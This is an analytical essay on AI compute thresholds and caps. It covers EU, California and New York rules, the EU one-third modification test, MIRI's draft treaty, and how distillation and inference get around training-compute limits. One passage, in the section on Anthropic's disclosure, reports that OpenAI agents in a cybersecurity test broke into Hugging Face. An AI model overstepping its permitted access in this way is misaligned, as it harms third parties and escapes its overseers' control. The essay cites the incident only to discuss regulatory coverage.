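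A large student model can come close to its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, with smaller models trained on its outputs. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6%, and the 1.5-billion-weight student scored 28.9%. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad ability with several times less compute, and saves much more if the developer wants only a narrow skill. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough, and the accounting company could fit them into one month's steps by using very large batches.

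*Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that, given enough data or compute, a distilled model predicts text no better than a model trained in the ordinary way. Distillation is more efficient only if a teacher model already exists and the distilled model's training stays below a certain size. A capped company can copy a stronger model from an uncapped company, but if the cap applied to everyone, there would eventually be no stronger model to copy.

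One way around this is to train a model on the output it produces with extra inference. Ord explains the method through AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program's network suggested moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. Training the network to predict the search's choices then made the next search stronger. At the end of training, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

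When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had visibly made this loop work for language models, and he listed several ways it could stall. But its main cost is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance drops about 73-fold a year, which suggests that generating good reasoning to train on is getting much cheaper too. The accounting company's step limit would count the training half of the loop but not the inference that produced the data. The EU's stricter method includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

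### Inference in existing rules

Ansari's September 2026 survey, *Beyond Training*, compared how the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice treat inference. All three base their rules on training compute, and the survey found that none attaches any duty to inference. The comparison is small and leaves out state laws such as California's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists inference as a gap in compute thresholds, along with distillation, fine-tuning and the reuse of existing models.

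Ord notes that the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. Inference can therefore affect how a developer assesses a model's risks, but using more of it doesn't make a developer subject to the compute threshold.

### Many small updates

Growth can also continue through the capped input if it is split into pieces that each stay under the limit. If the accounting company limited steps per update instead of per month, its engineers could run ten 1,000-step jobs in March. The monthly limit prevents that but still allows 12,000 steps every year. A lifetime limit of 12,000 would stop the total from growing, but if the company used all its steps in one busy year, it could never train the assistant on a new tax law after that.

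Existing laws also differ in which training computation they count toward a threshold. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations, and according to the text published by Counsel Stack, that total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then updates it repeatedly, using 6 × 10²³ each time. Each update is less than 1% of the original run, but the seventeenth brings the total above 10²⁶.

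Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The rule refers to a single modification. If each modification counts separately, a company could make three in a row at 30% each, for a total of 90%, without becoming a provider.

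A lifetime total catches slow accumulation, but it also keeps counting training that achieved nothing and updates that the company tested long ago. The accounting company could instead count steps since the last full outcome test and reset the count when the assistant passes. The count would then measure how much untested training the assistant has had. The company would need a similar record for memory and scaffold changes. Inference does not accumulate by itself, because computation used on today's ledger does not help with tomorrow's unless the assistant saves a note or trains on the result.

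### How much a cap still holds back

Defenders of caps can point out that extra inference can replace only so much training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off beyond some number of tokens in every period, and models with more training score higher at any token budget. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise puts the useful range of the trade at a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla's results also count against Ord's suggestion that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. But those results cover only single runs and leave out making many attempts and filtering them, which can help a great deal on tasks with checkable answers.

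Epoch AI analyzed firms with about a tenth of the leaders' compute and concluded that better algorithms, copied innovations and distillation together probably can't make up the difference. These firms have a strong incentive to find substitutes for compute, so this is good evidence that a tight cap would hold a developer back. They have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the leaders, which suggests that having less compute delays them rather than stopping them. But their own compute kept growing, which a fixed cap would prevent.

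Substitution also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, the 15-fold extra cost of a tenfold cut in training would disappear in 14 to 20 months. Part of the drop comes from better training of smaller models, which a strict cap could slow.

Capping several inputs at once leaves less room for growth through other inputs. If the company could use at most ten times as much inference, it could recover only about a sevenfold loss of training compute, according to the formula with an m of 0.85. But the caps would have to cover every input that matters, and some inputs have no useful quantity to cap. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. Each new cap also causes its own false alarms.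 For example, a limit on attempts per ledger would stop the assistant from checking its work.

Even a cap that only redirects growth can slow its effects. Ord calculates that if a system needs 100 times as much inference to reach some ability, a given set of chips can run only 1% as many copies. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study them. This delay helps when the danger comes from wide use, but much less when a few runs are enough to cause harm.

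### Honest drift, evasion and Goodhart's law

Most substitution of uncapped inputs for capped ones is ordinary engineering. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that developers of this year's leading models widely use distillation, often to make models cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An accounting company might add retries because its clients complained about errors, not to evade its step limit. The assistant can cause the same shift without anyone deciding on it, by writing itself better notes.

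An operator deliberately evades a limit when it chooses an input because nobody counts it, or divides its work so that no single part looks large. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) similarly distinguishes ordinary distillation from adversarial distillation, which often involves covertly accessing another developer's model and breaching its terms.

If growth shifts to uncapped inputs without any intent to evade the caps, it may be enough to require operators to report inference per task, where their training data came from and changes to the scaffold. Detecting deliberate evasion requires checks that don't depend on the operator's word. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. However, that readiness assumes the operator cooperates, and none of the twenty was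 adequate against a capable state.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Suppose that for two years the assistant's score on the 200 test ledgers rose in months with more training steps, so the company capped the steps. Its engineers would then look for improvements that need no additional steps. The score would keep rising while the number of steps stayed flat, and the correlation that justified the cap would disappear without anyone cheating. A limit on pretraining loss could similarly shift effort to reinforcement learning.

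Engineers have a strong reason to work around a limit on the step count if it is a ceiling, but very little if reaching it only triggers an afternoon of testing. The step count should therefore remain a better measure as a trigger than as a ceiling. The company would still have to rerun the 200 ledgers on a fixed schedule, because an assistant that improves through retries would never set off the trigger.

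## Training-compute thresholds in law and treaty proposals

Laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties on AI developers when the compute used to train a model passes a set threshold. These laws are the closest thing to a real-world test of limits on training inputs, but they do not cap compute. The most detailed proposal for a cap is a draft treaty that no country has adopted.

### Estimating the operations

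Engineers can estimate a language model's training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Computing the gradient takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra arithmetic that long texts require.

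LLM-jp-4, the Japanese model whose scores rose as its learning rate fell, has 8 billion weights and had processed about 10 trillion tokens by the end of its second training phase:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly using all the weights would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

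Outsiders who don't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on LessWrong, does this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It assumes 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a combined peak speed of 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

That speed applies to 8-bit arithmetic. The same chips do about half as many operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer could halve its operation count by switching to it. Heim and Koessler regard such details as minor, because the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, it doubles every six months. A twofold error is tolerable for a trigger, but under a ceiling it could determine whether a training run is legal.

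### What each line sets off

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties began in August 2025 |
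| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A transparency report for each new frontier model; a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's lower threshold is only an indicator. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP generally counts as general-purpose if it can produce text, speech, images or video. LLM-jp-4 used almost five times that much compute. The 10²⁵ threshold creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model equally capable. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine providers of these models.

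California's law applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the National Law Review, so a developer can come under it before the model exists. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a developer that meets only the compute test must produce a high-level transparency report. One that also meets the revenue test must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk, but it sets no standard for how safe the model has to be.

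*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the start date of New York's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the California and New York laws with a similar one in Illinois and describes all three as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither these three laws nor the EU's two tiers limit the size of the models a developer may train.

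California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions that contain the state's compute threshold. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler see similar practical advantages in compute.

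### The case for a first filter

Developers can estimate compute before training, when they cannot yet test the model or count its users. Of the properties of compute described earlier, this one matters most for a first filter.

Heim and Koessler say a training-compute threshold should help regulators identify models that might pose large-scale risks and make the companies concerned invest in understanding those risks. They also suggest combining compute with other measures as its correlation with capability weakens. Capability tests would help catch the most able models, and the number of users would catch the most widely used ones.

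Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from autumn 2024, puts more weight on cost. To use invented figures, suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year and a full set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $200,000 per model. Testing every model would cost $400 million, while testing only the 20 above the threshold would cost $4 million. Most of the saving would go to small developers, for whom testing might cost more than training.

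The piece defends compute thresholds only for abilities that no model yet has, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. If these abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, a regulator can set the threshold just above the current generation, test any model that exceeds it, and raise it if the tests find nothing. The method doesn't suit harms that small models already cause, such as fake sexual images, and it doesn't provide a way to contain a dangerous ability once models trained with less compute acquire it.

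It also assumes that the most capable models are those trained with the most compute, which was broadly true of language models up to 2024.

### Equal compute, unequal ability

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Many of her examples are small models that beat larger, older ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperforms Falcon 180B. By the formula above, Llama took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train (8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens), about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴ (180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion tokens).

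Hooker recommends updating thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. Heim and Koessler accept that she identifies real challenges, but think she misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. Her examples are stronger objections to some uses of thresholds than to others. Llama 3 came out after Falcon, so comparing them shows that a fixed compute threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of ability over time. A regulator who only wants to find the strongest new models can still use a threshold, provided someone keeps updating it.

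Models of the same generation also perform differently at the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) therefore uses thousands of test results to estimate the score that only the best models reach at each amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. On most kinds of task, that top score at a given compute stayed much the same from one generation of models to the next, but in mathematical reasoning it kept rising.

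A regulator who uses a compute threshold as a filter needs to know the most that a model below it might be able to do, so the useful measure is the highest capability reached with a given amount of training compute. For most tasks this upper limit is stable, which supports using compute as a filter, even though many models fall well below the limit and set off false alarms. Mathematical reasoning is a serious exception because developers have put much of their reinforcement learning into it.

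Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, explains why the correlation between training compute and capability has weakened. When the EU drafted its Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total mostly measured pretraining. Developers now divide their compute among several activities with very different returns.

Training a model to reason at length has produced especially large gains for the compute used. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that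 o1-high was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer. But if it is roughly right, a developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, add 10% for reasoning, and finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴, under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, with a model far stronger than the pretrained one.

Other compute may not be counted. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, the total usually includes the compute used to train the small model but not the large one. Reinforcement learning often uses a separate reward model to score outputs, and building one can require millions of sample answers. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on synthetic text from a stronger model, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's entire pretraining. Unlike the EU's rules, the revoked US executive order excluded this compute.

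Training-compute counts also miss gains from scaffolds and inference. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to files, databases and other software.

Epoch AI doubts that regularly updating the threshold can fix all these problems. If better pretraining methods were the only change, lawmakers could lower it every year or two. But an unweighted sum counts an operation used for reasoning the same as one used for pretraining, and nobody has measured the right weights or how the activities affect one another. Epoch AI still considers compute useful for selecting models for scrutiny, partly because the strongest abilities will probably continue to appear among the developers that use the most compute. It suggests adding tests, or regulating whole companies instead of single models. California's revenue tier is already a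 partial step towards regulating companies.

### Better algorithms

The same amount of training compute also produces a more capable model each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Across the plausible range, that tenfold reduction would take between 17 months and almost four years, so nobody can calculate in advance when a threshold will be out of date.

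In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues question what such averages mean. They tested important innovations in small models and could account for only a small part of the measured gain. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Small models have therefore improved much more slowly than the average suggests.

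More recent figures are informal. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to more compute and more spending on data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers basing limits on pretraining loss, which would at least reflect a better pretraining algorithm, while a count of operations would not.

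Heim and Koessler think a threshold may need to move either down or up as algorithms improve. Greater efficiency makes dangerous abilities possible with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But there are also reasons to raise it, since smaller firms can then reach the existing threshold too, and a regulator may have learned that models just above it are harmless.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the 10²⁵ proposal

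On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. These include models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

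Anthropic had led people to expect otherwise. In early 2025 it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger. Willison reproduced the statement on his blog.

The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The hardware estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos could still be right. If so, California's threshold covers the top of the range and misses the models just below it.

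Those models matter because some were the best available when they came out. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people had assumed, because much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger. He still considers compute fundamental to AI development, but wants regulation to account for what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

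McCandlish also argues that the 10²⁶ threshold caused California's law to miss a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover the break-in, while Herbosch (2026) found in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it was reportable under the EU's Act. McCandlish may be right about the threshold, but he works for a competitor and acknowledged that he has no access to other developers' training data. Pho points more generally to the narrowness of the law, which Governor Newsom signed after vetoing a broader bill. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because laboratories keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, though someone with the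 right to see the records could in principle verify them.

Anthropic described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported California's law. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might cover more Claude models than models from other companies. He presented this as acceptable.

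David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. In October he wrote on X that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he objected that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and that established companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

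McCandlish's disclosure weakens the first part of that objection. Leading models may reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but if some frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the gap between them and the proposed threshold is less than tenfold.

The argument about small firms is stronger. An H100 chip running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed would need about 3.5 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $7 million, or twice as much in 16-bit arithmetic. A well-funded start-up can already afford this, and the price will fall. A revenue floor like California's $500 million would exempt such a firm however many operations it used, which fits McCandlish's description of the 10²⁵ threshold as one for large developers. The compute threshold would then matter more for deciding which of a company's models to examine than for deciding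 which companies to regulate.

California may move further away from compute thresholds. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state government published recommendations in November that include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That definition depends on what the AI does, so the state could not apply it by counting operations alone.

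### A treaty with a real ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce limits of 10²⁴ FLOP on any training run and 10²³ FLOP on any post-training.

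Without the second limit, a developer could spend the full 10²⁴ FLOP on improving an existing strong model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have exceeded both limits. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning at a fifth of that, or 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics contest from 10% to 71%.

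The treaty's post-training limit restrains large-scale reinforcement learning but not small, well-chosen updates. It would not have applied to the training in *s1*, where fine-tuning on a thousand examples nearly doubled a model's score on the same contest. That training took seven hours on one H100, which at 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed comes to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of the limit.

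To make verification possible, countries would have to register and monitor any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A hidden cluster of exactly 16 H100s, running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Reaching that total sooner would require a larger cluster, which inspectors could look for.

The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling in about four and a half years. Repeatedly lowering the ceiling would ban harmless models that people already use and make verification harder, since smaller runs need fewer chips. MIRI instead proposes to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the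 treaty harder to verify.

Restricting research is much harder than restricting training. An improved algorithm may begin as an idea and a few small experiments, neither of which requires a registered cluster. The draft relies on legal prohibitions backed by several kinds of verification. Governments would have to decide which computer science counts as dangerous, and would need considerable power over what researchers may study and publish. Anyone who objects to giving governments that much power still has to explain how a fixed compute ceiling would remain effective as algorithms improve.

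The ceiling itself may slow research. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains depend on scale, researchers who are allowed to train only small models will benefit less from known methods and find it harder to discover new ones. The four-and-a-half-year estimate would then be too short, though AI systems that do research on algorithms could reduce the actual time.

Another proposal, Plan A, makes the opposite choice. As backslashN describes it, the plan would publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. From McCandlish's disclosure, backslashN infers that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may be already, which is a problem for that assumption. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause therefore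 could not last as long.

Nesov is less pessimistic. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this year's new methods cut the requirement by a factor of three. Reproducing the model would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling. His figures are guesses, and the dispute depends on how much compute the first seriously dangerous model will need and how quickly that amount falls afterwards.

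### From chips to steps, notes and context

The accounting company's limit will become outdated, as the compute thresholds have, so the company should review it on a fixed date, as California does, and whenever it changes the base model. The company also has to write down what counts toward the limit. A step limit that doesn't specify the batch size is as ambiguous as a compute limit that doesn't specify which of DeepSeek-V3's weights to include in the calculation.

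The company can't rely as easily on the evidence behind compute thresholds, because no scaling law relates its training steps, gigabytes of notes or tokens of context to ability.

Small updates also don't leave the same physical trace as frontier training, which needs thousands of scarce, expensive chips that draw a great deal of power, usually in a data centre whose owner keeps records. Suppose the accounting assistant runs on a 32-billion-weight model and is fine-tuned on 16 million tokens a month. Each month's fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is roughly two hours on one H100 and costs about $4. The company could repeat that job more than 30,000 times before reaching MIRI's post-training ceiling. If it secretly did twice the permitted training, the hardware records would show only two more hours on one chip.

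The cost argument for a filter is also weaker at this size. A developer that spends $50 million on a training run can afford $200,000 for tests, and a compute threshold directs the tests to such developers. A step limit isn't tied to wealth, so a two-person firm could reach it as easily as a large one.

Customs inspections and electricity meters will not detect a learning rate, which is a number in a program, or the 110-byte note about card payments. An outsider can check them only with access to the company's code and files, or through whoever hosts the model. If the accounting company fine-tunes the model on a provider's servers, the provider can log the learning rate, the number of steps and the length of every input. It can log the assistant's notes only when they pass through the model. If the company downloads the weights and runs them on its own machine, the provider can no longer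 check any of the four rules.

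## Compute rules for modifying an existing model

The accounting company fine-tunes another developer's model for its assistant. The European Union has a separate compute rule for companies that do this.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when the company doing the fine-tuning becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an "indicative criterion" for such a change:

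compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

Legally, a company becomes the provider of a new model by changing an existing one significantly, and exceeding the one-third threshold is evidence of such a change. In the draft that the Commission published for consultation, exceeding the threshold was enough to make a company a provider, but the final version made it only an indicator, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company could therefore become a provider with a smaller modification, or argue that a larger one did not change the model significantly.

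In its general FAQ, one of its simpler explanations, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates those circumstances with using more than a third of the original compute. A company that read only the FAQ would take one third to be a fixed boundary.

Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so the guidelines include fallback thresholds for a company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². These fallbacks are usually stricter than the main rule. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a company that knew this could use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before reaching the threshold, ten times as much as a company that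 didn't.

The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of weights unchanged, so whatever the model's size, a modifier uses a third of the original compute by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer, counting repeats.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, a company must count only the computation that directly contributes to changing the weights. For a model with systemic risk, it must also count the computation used to generate training data that isn't public. If it generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It must also count the computation used to train any other models whose weights it merges in. It can leave out the computation used for training reward models, training a teacher model used for distillation, and running safety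 tests.

### The original developer

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that originally trained the model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same developer does to it afterwards. The developer could double the training compute after release and sell the result under a new name, and the Commission would still consider it the same model.

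The European Commission explains this choice in its answers to companies' questions about the Act. Developers often make small changes to a model after release, and sometimes large ones. The Commission found it hard to define which changes matter. For now, it treats every version from one pretraining run as the same model to give developers legal certainty.

The original developer must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. If the model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must keep tracking its total training compute and notify the Commission if further training will take it past that threshold. The EU therefore adds up the original developer's training only to apply this threshold, since no amount of that training creates a new model.

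The difference also affects deadlines. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission acknowledges that this extra time may cover a version released now if it comes from an older pretraining run. But lawyers at DLA Piper read the guidelines as giving no extra time to an outside company whose modification makes it a provider. Two companies could therefore face different deadlines for the same change to the same model.

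If the accounting company fine-tunes a model on the model developer's servers, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. The Commission would decide case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

### A thousand examples against a third of the compute

The fine-tuning run in *s1*, which nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics contest, is far too small to reach a third. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 examples, or about 4.7 million tokens, and went through them five times:

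6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5 × 4.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The developer of the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had trained it on about 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 255,000 times (5.4 orders of magnitude) more than the fine-tuning run used. Estimating the run's compute from its chip-hours instead gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which narrows the gap only to 5.1 orders of magnitude. Under the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the run would still be more than 3,000 times too small on either estimate.

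The costs differ just as much. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, the seven chip-hours in *s1* cost about $14. Using a third of the base model's training compute would take about 800,000 chip-hours at 40% of the chip's 16-bit speed and cost about $1.6 million. If the accounting company's assistant ran on the same base model, its monthly fine-tuning would take about 31,000 years to reach a third of that model's training compute.

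Much larger adaptations can also use less than a third of the original model's training compute. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero greatly improved the model's mathematics, but Epoch AI estimates that it used only a fifth as much compute as training the base model. If another company had done that training, the compute criterion would not have made it a provider. The Commission could still have found a significant change, but it would have needed evidence from the model's behaviour.

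### What lawyers have seen in practice

Lawyers at DLA Piper report that some institutions' fine-tuning of open models quickly had a "material impact on model capabilities", with data sets that were not particularly large and far less than a third of the original compute. They conclude that a company could change a model significantly well before reaching the compute criterion. Their report is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't name the institutions or give test scores, but it agrees with the experiments on small training sets.

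Drawing on their work as compliance professionals, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the criterion may miss changes that need little compute but substantially alter a model's risks. They report that the Commission's AI Office acknowledged this limitation. They also describe a classification by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, in which potentially substantial changes include fine-tuning, distillation, changes to a model's core architecture and the removal of safeguards by manipulating the model's parameters.

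Other changes are less likely to count. One business that Endal and colleagues describe sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It changed the model's instructions and connected the model to clients' documents, but did not train it, and concluded that it had not become a provider of the model. By the same reasoning, the accounting assistant's notes and its retries on failed ledgers would not make the accounting company a provider, however much they improved the assistant's work.

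Endal and colleagues suggest two ways to handle the uncertainty. A cautious company can document every adaptation as a provider would. A company that wants less paperwork can do this only for changes that clearly alter the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or that use more than a third of the compute, but it may then have to defend its judgement.

Smaller modifications can also leave nobody responsible for updating the records. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that such a modification complies, though the original developer is implied. But modifiers have no legal duty to tell the developer what they changed, so Orrick recommends contracts that require them to report it. Such contracts are difficult for open models because a developer can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models if its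 licence restricts modification too much.

### Why the Commission set a high number

The Commission wanted most companies to be able to adapt existing models without taking on a developer's duties. Requiring a company to write a copyright policy before it can sell a baker an assistant trained to answer customers' questions would do little for the baker. The Commission also expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant because some of the duties are to document training data and comply with copyright law.

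For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original developer can't reasonably predict how such a large modification will change the risk, so the modifier should have to assess it. This implies that the original developer should be able to anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. A developer could do that by fine-tuning the model with little compute before release and testing what the training brings out. If developers did this well, a high compute threshold would be much easier to defend, because their risk assessments would already cover the dangerous effects of a 1,000-example update.

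The consequences of missing a modification also depend on the model. A company that becomes the provider of a modified ordinary model has duties only for its own modification, such as describing the new training data. If the modification falls below the compute criterion, the main loss is that information. For a systemic-risk model, the company's duties would also include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, securing it and reporting serious incidents. Missing a small modification that removes safeguards is therefore more serious than missing one that teaches a model to process invoices.

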